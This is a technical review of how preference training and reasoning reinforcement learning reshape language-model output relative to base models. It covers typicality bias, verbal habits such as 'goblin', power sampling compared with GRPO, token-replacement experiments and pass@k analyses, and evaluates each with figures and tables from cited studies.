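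A preference this slight can still have a large effect. In the usual reward model, it corresponds to a reward difference of log(52.4/47.6), or about 0.096. Tilting divides this by β, so at β = 0.1 the favored version becomes 2.6 times as likely relative to the other, and at β = 0.01 it becomes about 15,000 times as likely. A factor of 29 would require a β of about 0.03, which is within the range Slocum and colleagues report for preference training. The comparison is loose, since each favored abstract had several flagged words and the abstracts in a pair also differed in other ways. But it shows that a model can badly overuse a word that raters only mildly prefer.

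Later models suggest that developers can undo such habits. *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication* (2024) measured how OpenAI's models change word frequencies when they revise human text. GPT-5 no longer overused most of the signature words of earlier models, and it used "delve" less than the human writers had, with odds of about 0.7 to 1. GPT-5's base model may also have differed from those of earlier models, so this result doesn't show that post-training caused the change.

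### Goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces one of ChatGPT's verbal habits to a particular reward. After the launch of GPT-5.1, ChatGPT's use of "goblin" rose by 175 percent and "gremlin" by 52 percent, usually in metaphors. After a larger increase with GPT-5.4, the company found that the habit was concentrated among users who had chosen a "Nerdy" personality. That personality accounted for 2.5 percent of responses but 66.7 percent of goblin mentions, a rate per response about 78 times as high as in all other responses.

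The Nerdy personality's instructions called for playful language but did not mention goblins. OpenAI compared training outputs for the same tasks with and without "goblin" or "gremlin." In 76.2 percent of the datasets it checked, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style gave higher scores to the outputs with those words.

During training, creature words also became more common in responses without the Nerdy instructions, by nearly the same relative proportion. Multiplying a word's odds by a fixed factor in every context would have this effect, as long as the word stays rare. Token-level sharpening would make a word rarer wherever it was already an unlikely choice. OpenAI says the habit could spread further when developers reuse a model's outputs for supervised fine-tuning. It found many creature words in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data.

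We know which reward favored the habit and have good reason to think it was a cause. But the evidence is a company's account of its own product, and it gives no base-model probabilities, so it doesn't directly establish that a sentence with a goblin overtook one without in probability. The account also leaves open whether training strengthened a whole playful author or only the words. If it strengthened the author, other playful habits should have spread outside the Nerdy personality at the same rate as this one.

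### Typicality bias

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that preference training partly sharpens the base model because raters like familiar text. They call this tendency typicality bias and use the base model's log-probability as a measure of how familiar a text is. A learned reward then has two parts, apart from a noise term that is the same for every response to a prompt:

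r(y) = r_true(y) + b log p(y)

The first part is the real quality of the response, and b is the strength of the bias. Substituting this reward into the tilting formula from earlier gives

q(y) ∝ p(y)^(1 + b/β) × exp(r_true(y)/β)

The optimal distribution is the base distribution raised to a power, multiplied by a tilt that depends on how good the response is. When several responses are equally good, the tilt is the same for all of them, so their relative probabilities depend only on the base distribution raised to that power. A request for a joke has many acceptable answers, so a model trained this way would keep telling the joke that was most likely under the base model.

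When responses differ in quality, the bias makes reordering harder. A less probable response overtakes a more probable one only if its quality advantage exceeds (β + b) times the gap in log-probability, compared with β times the gap without the bias.

To estimate b, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which raters scored responses for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs with equal correctness scores and tested whether the response with higher base likelihood got the higher helpfulness score. The estimate of b was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5. In four other preference datasets, the preferred response was the more likely one in roughly 54 to 62 percent of pairs, depending on the dataset and base model.

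The estimate can't go directly into the formula, because Zhang and colleagues measured likelihood as an average per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole response. For responses of T tokens, a weight of 0.57 on the average equals a weight of 0.57/T on the total, so the exponent becomes 1 + 0.57/(βT).

| How 0.57 enters the formula | Exponent at β = 0.1 | Exponent at β = 0.01 |
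|---|---|---|
| As a weight on the total log-probability | 6.7 | 58 |
| As a weight on the average, 20 tokens | 1.29 | 3.9 |
| As a weight on the average, 200 tokens | 1.03 | 1.29 |

For a reply of 200 tokens, the bias is therefore much weaker than it looks from the formula. It still matters, because in an earlier example an exponent of 1.05 was enough to change a refusal rate from 1 to 93 percent. But it should affect one-line jokes much more than long essays. Between responses of different lengths, the bias isn't equivalent to raising probabilities to a power, because a long response can have a higher average per token than a short one while being far less probable as a whole.

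Some of the estimated bias may be a preference for quality, because two responses with the same correctness score can differ in clarity, and clear writing may be both more probable and more helpful. One of the four additional datasets, UltraFeedback, has ratings from GPT-4 instead of people. And when preference training follows supervised fine-tuning, the power applies to the fine-tuned model's distribution, which may rank responses differently from the base model.

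Repetitive output could also come from the amplified majority preferences that Slocum and colleagues describe. Their DPO-trained model kept giving the doctor in a two-sentence story the same name. If typicality is responsible, the tuned model should settle on the base model's most likely response, whereas amplified preferences could make it settle on a different one.

*Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts* (2024) tests models on texts where numbers determine how likely each option should be. On average, chat models gave their top token a probability 43 percentage points above the correct value, but that token matched the base model's top token in only 48 percent of cases. Differences in prompt format might explain some of the mismatches, but sharpening the base model's token probabilities can't explain any of them, because it would leave the same token ranked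 first.

Zhang and colleagues also propose a remedy, which is to ask the model for several responses with a probability for each, then sample from that list. In creative writing, this made output 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as direct requests did. When asked to name a US state, models tended to repeat a few, such as California and Texas, but the probabilities they listed closely matched how often the states appear in a large web corpus. The tuned model evidently keeps information about the wider distribution. The remedy's success doesn't confirm that typicality bias caused the narrowing, because changing the prompt could work whatever the cause. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) finds the same gap between describing and sampling, but attributes it to how post-training changes the sampling of individual responses.

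### Which change explains which habit

Typicality bias is a plausible cause of stock jokes, familiar plots and safe phrasing, where many answers are equally good and the base model already favors one. It is a poor explanation for "nuanced" and "underscore", because the base model seldom wrote these words and a preference for likely text would have discouraged them. Juzek and Ward's raters apparently liked them for some other reason. Goblins are an even clearer case of a reward for something unusual.

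Some repeated details probably come from imitation. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) notes that names such as Elara and Elias recur in model-written fiction, and that different models favor different names. It cites work that traced one model's stories about Elias and a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in its post-training data. A model can learn a habit from such examples even if raters have no bias toward it and the base model gave it a low probability.

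Stock openings and lists could come from the model writing as a different author, an assistant, since existing transcripts of assistants contain both. But these habits don't all seem to depend on the same mechanism. When Chen and colleagues retrained only the base model's output layer, its answer to the addition problem reproduced the aligned model's opening and its closing "Therefore", but not its numbered list. Hedges such as "However" also rose from low ranks in the base model in Lin and colleagues' comparison, but that comparison cannot show whether raters rewarded the caution or the example responses contained it.

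Of the assistant's habits of style, greater length is the hardest to explain by sharpening. If replies above a certain length make up 10 percent of a base model's output and 90 percent of an assistant's, training has multiplied their odds by 81. At β = 0.1, a reward advantage of 0.44 is enough to produce that change. Raising the base distribution to a power would usually favor shorter replies instead. A typicality bias on the per-token average need not oppose the change, because it doesn't penalize length itself.

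## What reasoning training changes that sharpening does not

Mathematics is a favorable case for sharpening. A base model's training text contains many correct solutions, and a step that follows logically from the previous one is often easier to predict than a mistake. If correct solutions tend to be the most likely ones, raising the base distribution to a power could improve a model's answers about as much as training it on a reward for correctness.

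### Power sampling against reinforcement learning

Karan and Du tested this idea without training a model. Their method, power sampling, approximates the power distribution with α = 4 by writing a response and repeatedly revising it:

1. The base model writes a block of 192 tokens.
2. The sampler picks a random position in everything written so far, and the model rewrites the text from there to the end of the block.
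3. The sampler keeps either the new version or the old one, with a probability that depends on how likely each is under the base model.
4. After ten rewrites, the model adds the next block. This continues until the response ends or reaches 3,072 tokens.

The third step uses a rule from statistics called Metropolis–Hastings. It accepts a rewrite x′ of the text x with probability

min(1, [p(x′)^α / p(x)^α] × [g(x | x′) / g(x′ | x)])

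where g(x′ | x) is the probability of proposing x′ when the current text is x. The rule only needs the ratio of two power probabilities, so the constant Z_α cancels. If the model proposed rewrites by ordinary sampling, the product would reduce to the ratio of the two passages' base probabilities, raised to the power α − 1. At α = 4, the sampler would always accept a new passage twice as likely as the old one, and would accept one half as likely with probability 1/8. Karan and Du propose rewrites at a temperature of 1/4, which changes these numbers but not the target. With unlimited rewrites, the samples would follow the power distribution exactly. Ten per block is a compromise, and even that generates about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

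Power sampling was compared with GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a standard algorithm for reasoning RL. GRPO samples several answers to each problem and scores each one against the group's average. The GRPO models were trained on problems from MATH, the dataset from which MATH-500 is drawn.

| MATH-500 accuracy | Ordinary sampling | Temperature 1/4 | Power sampling | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
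| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.6% | 69.0% | 74.8% | 78.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.8% | 62.8% | 70.6% | 74.0% |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | 40.0% | 47.8% | 50.8% | 40.6% |

For the two Qwen models, power sampling recovers 87 and 86 percent of the improvement from GRPO. Lowering the temperature alone recovers 67 and 54 percent. The result for Phi-3.5-mini-instruct is less informative, because GRPO barely improved that model and it had already been instruction-tuned.

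Power sampling also beat GRPO on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, for all three models. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, it beat GRPO only for Phi. But GRPO had trained the models only on mathematics, so these comparisons measure how well that training carries over to other subjects, not whether sharpening could match training that rewards working code.

Karan and Du also measured the average per-token likelihood of the MATH-500 responses under the base model. GRPO's responses were concentrated at the high end, and those from power sampling were slightly lower. Sharpening would produce this pattern, but so would tilting if correct solutions are usually likely under the base model. The per-token average also doesn't determine which of two complete responses is more likely.

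Ji, Tutunov and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Power Sampling*, replaced the rewriting with a look ahead. Under the power distribution, the probability of the next token w after the text c is proportional to

p(w | c)^α × Σ p(z | c, w)^α

where the sum runs over every possible completion z. The first factor is what a lower temperature would use. The second depends on what could follow. The sampler estimates the second factor by having the model continue each of eight candidates eight times. It was up to ten times faster than Karan and Du's method, and on MATH-500 it came within about three percentage points of GRPO for Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-Math-7B and DeepSeek-Math-7B. A majority vote over 16 ordinary samples reached 78.9 percent with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, slightly above GRPO. In this setup, several ways of using what the base model already favors come close to reinforcement learning.

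### Smaller gains on harder problems

The gap was much wider in later experiments with other models. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang and colleagues trained three base models with GRPO on about 17,000 mathematics problems, then ran Karan and Du's sampler on the original base models.

| MATH-500 accuracy | Ordinary sampling | Power sampling | RL model | Share of RL gain recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
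| Qwen3-4B-Base | 71.10% | 73.45% | 84.37% | 17.7% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 75.98% | 78.53% | 89.26% | 19.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 46.15% | 49.65% | 59.27% | 26.7% |

Power sampling gave no consistent gain on AIME, a harder American high-school contest. With Qwen3-4B-Base, it scored 9.58 percent on the 2024 problems, compared with 10.00 percent for ordinary sampling. On the 2025 problems, it scored 13.75 percent, compared with 9.58 for ordinary sampling, but greedy decoding scored 13.33. With Qwen3-8B-Base, power sampling did worse than ordinary sampling in both years. The RL models scored between 23 and 27 percent. Each contest has only 30 problems, so differences of a few points between the methods without RL are unreliable.

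The sampler also made some of the longer responses worse. The share that ended without a final answer rose from 12.2 to 22.4 percent, and the share that ended in repetition rose from 6.7 to 13.1 percent. Searching for likely text can produce repetition because repeated text is easy to predict.

Mittal and colleagues found a similar difference between easier and harder problems. With Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, power sampling scored 65.8 percent on MATH-500, close to the 66.9 percent that the model reached after training on correctness. On Minerva-Math, power sampling scored 30.7 percent and the trained model 27.2 percent. But with Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 on the hard contests AIME and HMMT, power sampling did worse than ordinary sampling, while training on correctness did better.

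### What could reconcile the results

Part of the disagreement comes from the starting point. Zhang and colleagues measured gains from a base model sampled at a temperature of 0.6, so their figures exclude some of the benefit of lowering the temperature. If we measure Karan and Du's results from a temperature of 1/4, power sampling recovers 61 and 70 percent of the GRPO gain instead of 87 and 86 percent. Those shares are still far above 17.7 to 26.7 percent, so the starting point can't be the whole explanation.

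The reinforcement learning may also have had different effects in the two studies. In Karan and Du's comparison, GRPO lengthened Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average MATH-500 response only from 600 to 671 tokens. Zhang and colleagues' RL version of Qwen3-4B-Base averaged 6,504 tokens on AIME, twice the base model's 3,248. Sharpening may nearly match training that mostly makes familiar short solutions more reliable, but fall well short of training that teaches a model to work at much greater length.

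Sampling was harder in the later experiments. Zhang and colleagues allowed 8,192 tokens per response but kept the original 16 blocks with ten rewrites each, so a full block had 512 tokens instead of 192. Karan and Du note that larger blocks need more rewrites, so some of the weak performance on AIME could come from a poor approximation to the power distribution.

An example from Ji and colleagues helps explain a more basic reason that difficulty matters. A model has to work out 2 + 2. With probability 0.4 it makes a plan and is right 95 percent of the time, and with probability 0.6 it guesses and is right 55 percent of the time. A temperature of 1/4 makes it guess more often, about 84 percent of the time. But the most likely complete response is a plan followed by the right answer, with a probability of 0.38, so the power distribution with α = 4 raises the model's accuracy from 71 to 86 percent.

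On a harder problem, guesses would be right less often. If only 30 percent were right, a wrong guess would become the most likely response, with probability 0.42. Sharpening with the same power would then reduce the model's accuracy from 56 to 41 percent. Tilting the original model with a right-or-wrong reward and β = 0.5 would increase its accuracy from 56 to 90 percent.

Sharpening therefore helps when the base model's most likely solutions are right and hurts when they are wrong. Qwen3-4B-Base gets 71 percent of its MATH-500 samples right but only about 10 percent of its AIME samples, so a likely response to an AIME problem is much more often wrong. AIME problems are harder and their solutions are longer, so the experiments can't separate this effect from that of longer responses.

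### Samplers that miss their target

Power sampling might fail because the sampler misses the power distribution, even if that distribution is a good target. Talwar and colleagues examined this possibility by testing the samplers and then training models directly toward the distribution.

One of the samplers keeps 64 partial responses, gives each a weight, and periodically copies those with large weights and drops the rest. With the exponent α set to 4, the weights became so uneven that within 64 tokens the 64 responses were equivalent to only about eight independent samples. By the end, all 64 descended from six distinct beginnings. Changing α hardly changed how likely the sampled responses were under the base model, although a larger α should have made them more likely.

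Talwar and colleagues then tried a simple search that doesn't approximate a power of the model's distribution. It generates 16 responses at a low temperature and, every 64 tokens, keeps the four most likely and copies them. On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-7B scored 70.0 percent with this search and 70.6 percent with the more elaborate sampler. The instruct version scored 76.9 percent with both. The samplers' gains therefore seem to come mostly from selecting likely text and don't depend on approximating a particular power.

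Mittal and colleagues' results also suggest that the samplers are inexact. At α = 1, the power distribution is the original distribution, so an exact sampler should match ordinary sampling. But at that setting, their version of Karan and Du's sampler scored 47.7 percent on MATH-500, compared with 58.3 percent for ordinary sampling. The gap came from either the sampler or a difference in evaluation settings, not from sharpening.

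Talwar and colleagues avoided the samplers by training models toward the power distribution with the log-probability reward described earlier. They trained in stages at α = 1.5, 2, 3 and 4, then measured accuracy at α = 4.

| MATH-500 accuracy | Low temperature | Sampler | Trained toward the power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 63.1% | 70.6% | collapsed |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 75.4% | 76.9% | 78.4% |
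| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | 41.7% | 46.6% | 43.6% |

The trained version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct did better than every sampler, and its GPQA score rose from 35.9 to 41.0 percent. For Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, training did worse than the sampler on MATH-500 and made almost no difference on GPQA. The only model without instruction tuning collapsed into very short responses.

These results also come from an approximation of the power distribution. The training loss equals the KL divergence from the target minus log Z_α. Because Z_α is unknown, a falling loss shows that the model is getting closer to the target but not how far it still is from it. Even so, the collapse of Qwen2.5-7B is what we would expect, since the power distribution favors short responses.

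Karan and Du's sampler did not shorten responses, which averaged 679 tokens on MATH-500, compared with 600 for ordinary sampling. Talwar and colleagues argue that samplers of this kind keep a reasonable length because they fail to converge. On this view, power sampling works partly because it stops well short of the power distribution.

### Rewarding likelihood or correctness

Mittal and colleagues compared training Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with a likelihood reward and with a correctness reward. The likelihood reward eventually reduced the model's accuracy on MATH-500 to 19.6 percent. The correctness reward raised accuracy from 58.3 to 66.9 percent, and it stayed there.

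The collapse occurred because the objective stopped favoring good answers, not because optimization failed. In a similar run with the 4-billion-parameter model, the likelihood reward rose throughout training, while accuracy on held-out problems first improved and then fell. Response length and entropy fell steadily.

Response length explains the collapse, but not the whole advantage of the correctness reward. When Mittal and colleagues fixed the response length during training, the best score was 63.1 percent with the likelihood reward and 65.8 percent with the correctness reward. At a fixed length, likely solutions were better than average, but selecting them improved the model less than rewarding right answers did.

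All three models were instruct models, so earlier post-training may already have reordered their responses. Talwar and colleagues think such models tolerate sharpening better because chat training makes them better at producing responses of an appropriate length. The experiment therefore compares two ways of improving an instruct model, and doesn't measure how much either reward would improve a base model.

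Mittal and colleagues also combined the two approaches by sharpening the starting distribution and tilting it by correctness. The correctness reward worked best alone on the easier problems, though mild sharpening with an exponent of α = 1.25 sometimes helped slightly on the harder ones. A larger exponent, or less weight on correctness, made training unstable.

### Replacing a few of the base model's tokens

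A response differs from another in many places, so it isn't obvious which differences account for the RL model's higher accuracy. Zhang and colleagues investigated this by letting Qwen3-4B-Base write almost all of each response and inserting a few tokens from its RL version. At every position:

1. Both models read the problem and the response so far.
2. The program compares the token that each model ranks first.
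3. If the two agree, the base model samples the next token as usual.
4. If they differ, the program inserts the RL model's top token.
5. Both models continue from the extended text.

The RL model supplied about 4 percent of the tokens, which raised pass@1 from 10.00 to 18.44 percent on the 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025, with 16 attempts at each. The RL model itself scored 19.32 percent, so the replacements recovered about 90 percent of the gain (95 percent confidence interval, 77 to 109 percent).

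Four percent of an average 6,217-token response is still about 250 tokens. The responses were almost as long as the RL model's and nearly twice as long as the base model's. As with Nudging, each inserted token becomes part of the text that the base model continues, so a few insertions can redirect everything that follows.

Every mixed response began with "Alright", the RL model's usual first word. Zhang and colleagues tested two intermediate versions to separate the effect of this word from that of later replacements.

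| How the response is written | AIME pass@1 |
|---|---|
| Base model alone | 10.00% |
| Base model, starting with "Alright" | 13.23% |
| The same, with the base model's own top token wherever the models disagree | 14.74% |
| RL model's top token wherever the models disagree | 18.44% |
| RL model alone | 19.32% |

Starting the response with "Alright" recovers about a third of the gain without further help from the RL model. The word conditions the model's output, possibly by signaling the kind of document in which someone works through a problem at length. *Base Models Can Reason by Taking a Cue from Training Data* (2026), which Zhang and colleagues cite, recovered much of an RL gain with similar short openings.

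The version that uses the base model's own top token is the most relevant to sharpening, because it amounts to greedy decoding wherever the models disagree. It scored only 1.5 points higher than "Alright" alone, about as much as scores vary between repeated runs. Using the RL model's tokens at those positions instead added another 3.7 points. By construction, the base model did not rank these tokens first, so token-by-token sharpening would have made them less likely relative to its top choice. Sharpening whole responses could still promote some of them, as the earlier examples with low-ranked opening tokens showed, but power sampling did not recover the gain on these problems.

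### Copying the words without the judgment

The RL model writes "Wait" about 5.7 times per response, and the base model about 0.3 times. The word often introduces a check. In one successful response, the base model had reached a total of 809 and was about to go on when the RL model inserted "Wait". The text then continued with a warning about double-counting.

Inserting "Wait" by a fixed rule lowered the base model's accuracy. One rule forced the word whenever the model was about to write a section heading directly after a formula, and accuracy fell from 10.00 to 4.48 percent. Another forced it whenever it was among the base model's five most likely next tokens, and accuracy fell to 6.25 percent. All 282 responses with six or more of these insertions were wrong, although the RL model uses the word nearly that often. The base model could pause at these points, but pausing to reconsider can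 interrupt sound reasoning.

Zhang and colleagues examined 38 successful responses to problems that the base model had failed in all 16 attempts. The RL model had changed the text at 9,099 places. About 75 percent of the changes were to ordinary content words, including paraphrases, 12 percent were to mathematical formatting, 2.2 percent were to numbers, and 2.1 percent were to opening or pause words such as "Alright" and "Wait". The experiment did not test each change separately, so some may have contributed nothing.

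The positions where training changed the predictions most were easy to identify from the base model alone. Zhang and colleagues took the 10 percent of positions where the base and trained models' next-token distributions differed most. A single measure of the base model's uncertainty, such as entropy, ranked a position from this group above one from the rest 94 to 96 percent of the time. But uncertainty doesn't show which option leads to a right answer. Raising the base model's probabilities to a power adds no information about that, while training with a reward for correctness can favor the second or third option when it works better than the first.

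### How unlikely were the promoted tokens?

In *Sparse but Critical*, Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026) looked at how plausible RL models' choices were under the base model. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with two versions of it trained with RL. One was trained with SimpleRL, a recipe that keeps changes small, and the other with DAPO, a variant of GRPO that drops the KL penalty and lets the probability of a rare token rise further in each update.

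They had each RL model answer the AIME problems, then gave the base model the same text and compared the two next-token distributions at every position. The distributions were nearly identical at more than 83 percent of positions for DAPO and more than 98 percent for SimpleRL. At the positions where they clearly differed, the RL model's top token had usually been a strong candidate already:

| RL model's top token, where the models clearly differ | DAPO | SimpleRL |
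|---|---|---|
| Among the base model's top three | over 80% | over 90% |
| Base probability below 0.01 | about 5% | almost none |

At about 30 percent of these positions, training changed the probabilities but not the top token, which could be sharpening. At most of the others, the RL model's top token was different but already plausible under the base model. DAPO promoted unlikely tokens more often than SimpleRL did, and it also produced the more accurate model. Meng and colleagues therefore suggest that these rare promotions may matter, although they did not test them separately.

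They did test the divergent positions as a group, by exchanging tokens in both directions. When the base model generated the response but used tokens sampled from the DAPO model at divergent positions, its accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 8 to over 44 percent, with about 280 changed tokens per response. In the reverse exchange, about 173 changed tokens were enough to reduce the DAPO model's accuracy from 44.8 to below 8.5 percent. For SimpleRL, fewer than 40 changed tokens were enough in either direction. Accuracy changed gradually as more tokens were exchanged, so the gain did not depend on a single token.

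Most of the base model's tokens looked reasonable in context, but enough of them removed the benefit of training. A token can therefore seem as good as another and still lead to a worse continuation.

Plausible tokens can also add up to a response that the base model would almost never write, so promoting only second-choice tokens can greatly change how whole responses rank. Suppose two responses differ at 250 positions. At each one, the first response has the base model's top token, with probability 0.5, and the second has its next choice, with probability 0.3. If the remaining tokens have the same probabilities in both, the second response is about 10⁵⁵ times less probable, and only reordering could make it more likely than the first. The remaining tokens in real responses don't match this closely, so the example doesn't establish how the RL models' responses rank.

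### Right answers against wrong ones

Together, the experiments suggest that a correctness reward mainly raises right solutions relative to wrong ones, and that the solutions it promotes consist largely of tokens that were already fairly likely under the base model. Sharpening can produce some of the same gains when the base model already ranks right solutions high, but when it doesn't, the reward supplies information that the base probabilities lack.

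The models' most common answers on AIME suggest reordering but don't prove it. Zhang and colleagues took 16 samples per problem from each model. The most common answer was right on 20 of the 120 problems for Qwen3-4B-Base and on 31 for the RL model. Sharpening the total probabilities of the answers would have kept the base model's most common answer in first place on every problem. However, sharpening the probabilities of individual solutions can change which answer is most common, and 16 samples give only a rough estimate of which answer that is.

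The doubling of response length on AIME is harder to attribute to sharpening. By the earlier formula for a mixture of authors, sharpening would favor a style with responses twice as long only if that style had less than half the shorter style's entropy per token, or if the base model already used it much more often. Qwen3-4B-Base rarely began responses with the RL model's usual opening phrase, so it probably didn't favor the longer style before training.

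Among right solutions, reasoning RL can behave much more like sharpening. Talwar and colleagues cite *Rewarding the Unlikely*, by He, Fried and Welleck (2025), for the finding that GRPO tends to give additional probability to responses that the base model already ranked highly. Training on samples offers a simple reason. In a model where every response has its own adjustable score, and its probability is proportional to the exponential of that score, the average update to the score of response y is

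step size × q(y) × [r(y) − average reward]

A common right answer therefore gains more than a rare one, because the model samples it more often. In the earlier example with two right answers at 30 and 5 percent, exact tilting kept their ratio at 6 to 1, but a single update with a step size of one would raise it to about 7 to 1. The update would also raise both right answers relative to the common wrong one. This is only a rough guide because real models share weights across responses, but it shows how training can reorder right and wrong answers while concentrating probability on the right answers that were already common.

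Zhang and colleagues' samples show this concentration. Out of 16 responses to a problem, the base model wrote an average of 15.6 distinct openings and the RL model only 3.2. The base model with the replaced tokens wrote 9.7. Its accuracy was close to the RL model's, and with 256 attempts per problem it solved more problems than the RL model did. Replacing the tokens therefore produced most of the gain in accuracy with less than half the loss of variety.

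The main objection is that training can improve a model even when the reward carries little information about correctness. *Spurious Rewards*, by Shao, Li and colleagues, which Talwar and colleagues cite, found gains in mathematics from rewards only weakly, or even negatively, related to right answers. Such gains can't come from learning which answers are right, but they could come from sharpening. Karan and Du took the GRPO setup for their Qwen models from the same work, so part of the improvement that power sampling matched may be of this kind. The objection is weaker against Mittal and colleagues' experiment, where correctness was the better reward within a single training setup.

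A more direct test would plot tuned against base log-probability, as described earlier, for many correct and incorrect solutions to the same problem. Sharpening would put all the solutions on one line, while tilting by correctness would put the correct ones on a separate, higher line. If training also favors the more common correct solutions, as the update rule suggests, that higher line should have a slope above one. The published comparisons of accuracy, token ranks and average likelihood can't distinguish these patterns.

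## Long training runs and outputs the base model rarely samples

Meng and colleagues found that the tokens reasoning RL promotes were mostly plausible under the base model already. A longer run makes more updates, so it could move a model further. Researchers disagree about whether long runs reach solutions that the base model almost never writes.

### Giving the base model many attempts

The main evidence that they don't comes from Yue and colleagues. As in the reversal described earlier, the base model overtook its trained version on every benchmark when given enough attempts. They tested Llama-3.1-8B and three sizes of Qwen2.5, trained with GRPO on MATH and on GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems. On Minerva, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 percentage points ahead at 128 attempts. Two stronger recipes, DAPO and Oat-Zero, gave the trained model an initial lead of nearly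 30 points, but the base model still caught up with more attempts.

The base model solved nearly all the AIME 2024 problems that the trained model solved. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this, because among the GSM8K problems that the base model solved in fewer than 5 percent of attempts, 24 of 25 had at least one response with sound reasoning. More training didn't widen the range of problems the trained model could solve. In one run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 percent while pass@256 steadily fell.

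Yue and colleagues also raised a trained model's sampling temperature until its output was as varied as the base model's. If training had only lowered the temperature of every next-token prediction, this would have restored the base model's predictions, and the two models would have solved the same number of problems. The trained model still solved fewer than the base model, so training had changed something besides the temperature.

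A smaller experiment supports the same conclusion. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examines 29 GSM8K problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong with greedy decoding and right after reasoning RL. Correct solutions were already well within the base model's range, since it solved all 29 problems within 64 samples and 23.5 percent of single samples were right. But a lower temperature can't explain the improvement, because greedy decoding failed on all 29.

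To test whether the base model could have written the trained model's responses, Yue and colleagues measured perplexity, which is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token:

perplexity = exp(−(1/T) × log p(y | x))

Qwen2.5-7B and its trained version each wrote 16 responses to each of two randomly chosen AIME 2024 problems. The base model then scored the responses by perplexity, which is 1 when a model predicts every token with certainty and higher otherwise. The trained model's responses had perplexities similar to the lowest among the base model's own, so they resembled text the base model tends to write.

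This is direct evidence about base likelihood, but it covers two problems and one recipe, SimpleRL, which changes models relatively little. Perplexity is also a per-token average, so it can't rank complete responses by probability. A 1,000-token response with a perplexity of 1.2 has a probability of about 10⁻⁷⁹, while a 500-token response with a perplexity of 1.4 is about a million times more probable.

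### What repeated failure can establish

If a model solves a problem with probability s per attempt, it fails all n independent attempts with probability (1 − s)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 percent and solving for s gives the highest success rate still reasonably compatible with n failures, roughly 3/n when n is large.

| Failures in a row | Success rate could still be as high as | Chance of detecting a rate of 1 in 10,000 |
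|---|---|---|
| 8 | 31% | 0.08% |
| 1,024 | 0.29% | 10% |
| 8,192 | 0.037% | 56% |
| 16,384 | 0.018% | 81% |

So 1,024 failures don't establish that a model can't solve a problem. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) points out that no finite number of samples can distinguish a probability of zero from a very small one. A language model gives every possible string some positive probability, but a sampler can reduce that probability to zero. The sampler Yue and colleagues used did this for some responses, because at each position it kept only the most likely tokens that together had 95 percent of the probability.

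Pass@k also doesn't distinguish one right response from another. Suppose a base model solves a problem 10 percent of the time with algebra and once in a billion attempts with a geometric argument. If training makes the model usually use the geometric argument, pass@k at large k will hardly change, even though the base model almost never wrote that argument. Yue and colleagues' evidence on solved problems wouldn't show this change, and only their small perplexity test could detect it.

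### ProRL's gains and losses

ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning) is the best-known attempt to go beyond the base model's abilities by training for longer. Liu, Diao and colleagues published it in 2025 and claimed that it expands the range of problems a model can solve, including some that the starting model never solved. They argue that base models catch up with trained models mainly in domains where pretraining prepared them well, such as mathematics, and that reinforcement learning can add much more elsewhere. They therefore included logic puzzles that were hard for the starting model. Yang (2026) reports in *What Outcome RL Buys* that the second version of the model was trained for 3,000 steps.

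The starting model was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, not a base model. It had already learned to reason at length by imitating a larger model, DeepSeek-R1, and the comparison does not measure any reordering that happened during that imitation.

*The Invisible Leash*, which shares four authors with ProRL, rechecks the claim problem by problem. It gives the starting model and the trained model the same number of attempts, mostly between 1,024 and 16,384, and records which problems each solves at least once.

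| Trained model | Solved by both | Gained | Lost | Solved by neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL, version 1 | 2,400 | 36 | 163 | 805 |
| ProRL, version 2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus (14B) | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |

Some gains and losses must be due to chance. A problem that both models solve about once in 1,000 attempts will often be counted as solved for only one of them. But chance would produce about as many gains as losses, and ProRL's second version lost more than three and a half times as many problems as it gained.

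On the puzzle leg_counting, which asks for the total number of legs in a list of animals, the starting model overtakes ProRL when both get more attempts. With one attempt, ProRL solved 28 percent of the problems and the starting model solved 4 percent. With 1,024 attempts, ProRL solved 30 percent and the starting model solved 40 percent. The extra attempts added only two points for ProRL, so it either solved a problem almost at once or practically never.

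Other puzzles support Liu and colleagues' claim better. On three of them, including a hard version of graph coloring, ProRL was still ahead at the largest number of attempts. Of the 48 problems that version 2 gained, 39 were outside mathematics, which fits their argument about domains. But a large gain in accuracy often left the range of solvable problems unchanged. On another graph coloring task, ProRL was right on 96 percent of single attempts and the starting model on 12 percent, but both solved every problem within 2,048 attempts.

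Sharpening could explain the losses if the right responses were improbable. Training on samples could also explain them, because improving performance on one problem may worsen it on another that depends on the same weights. Exact tilting by a correctness reward can't explain them, because it never makes a right response less likely.

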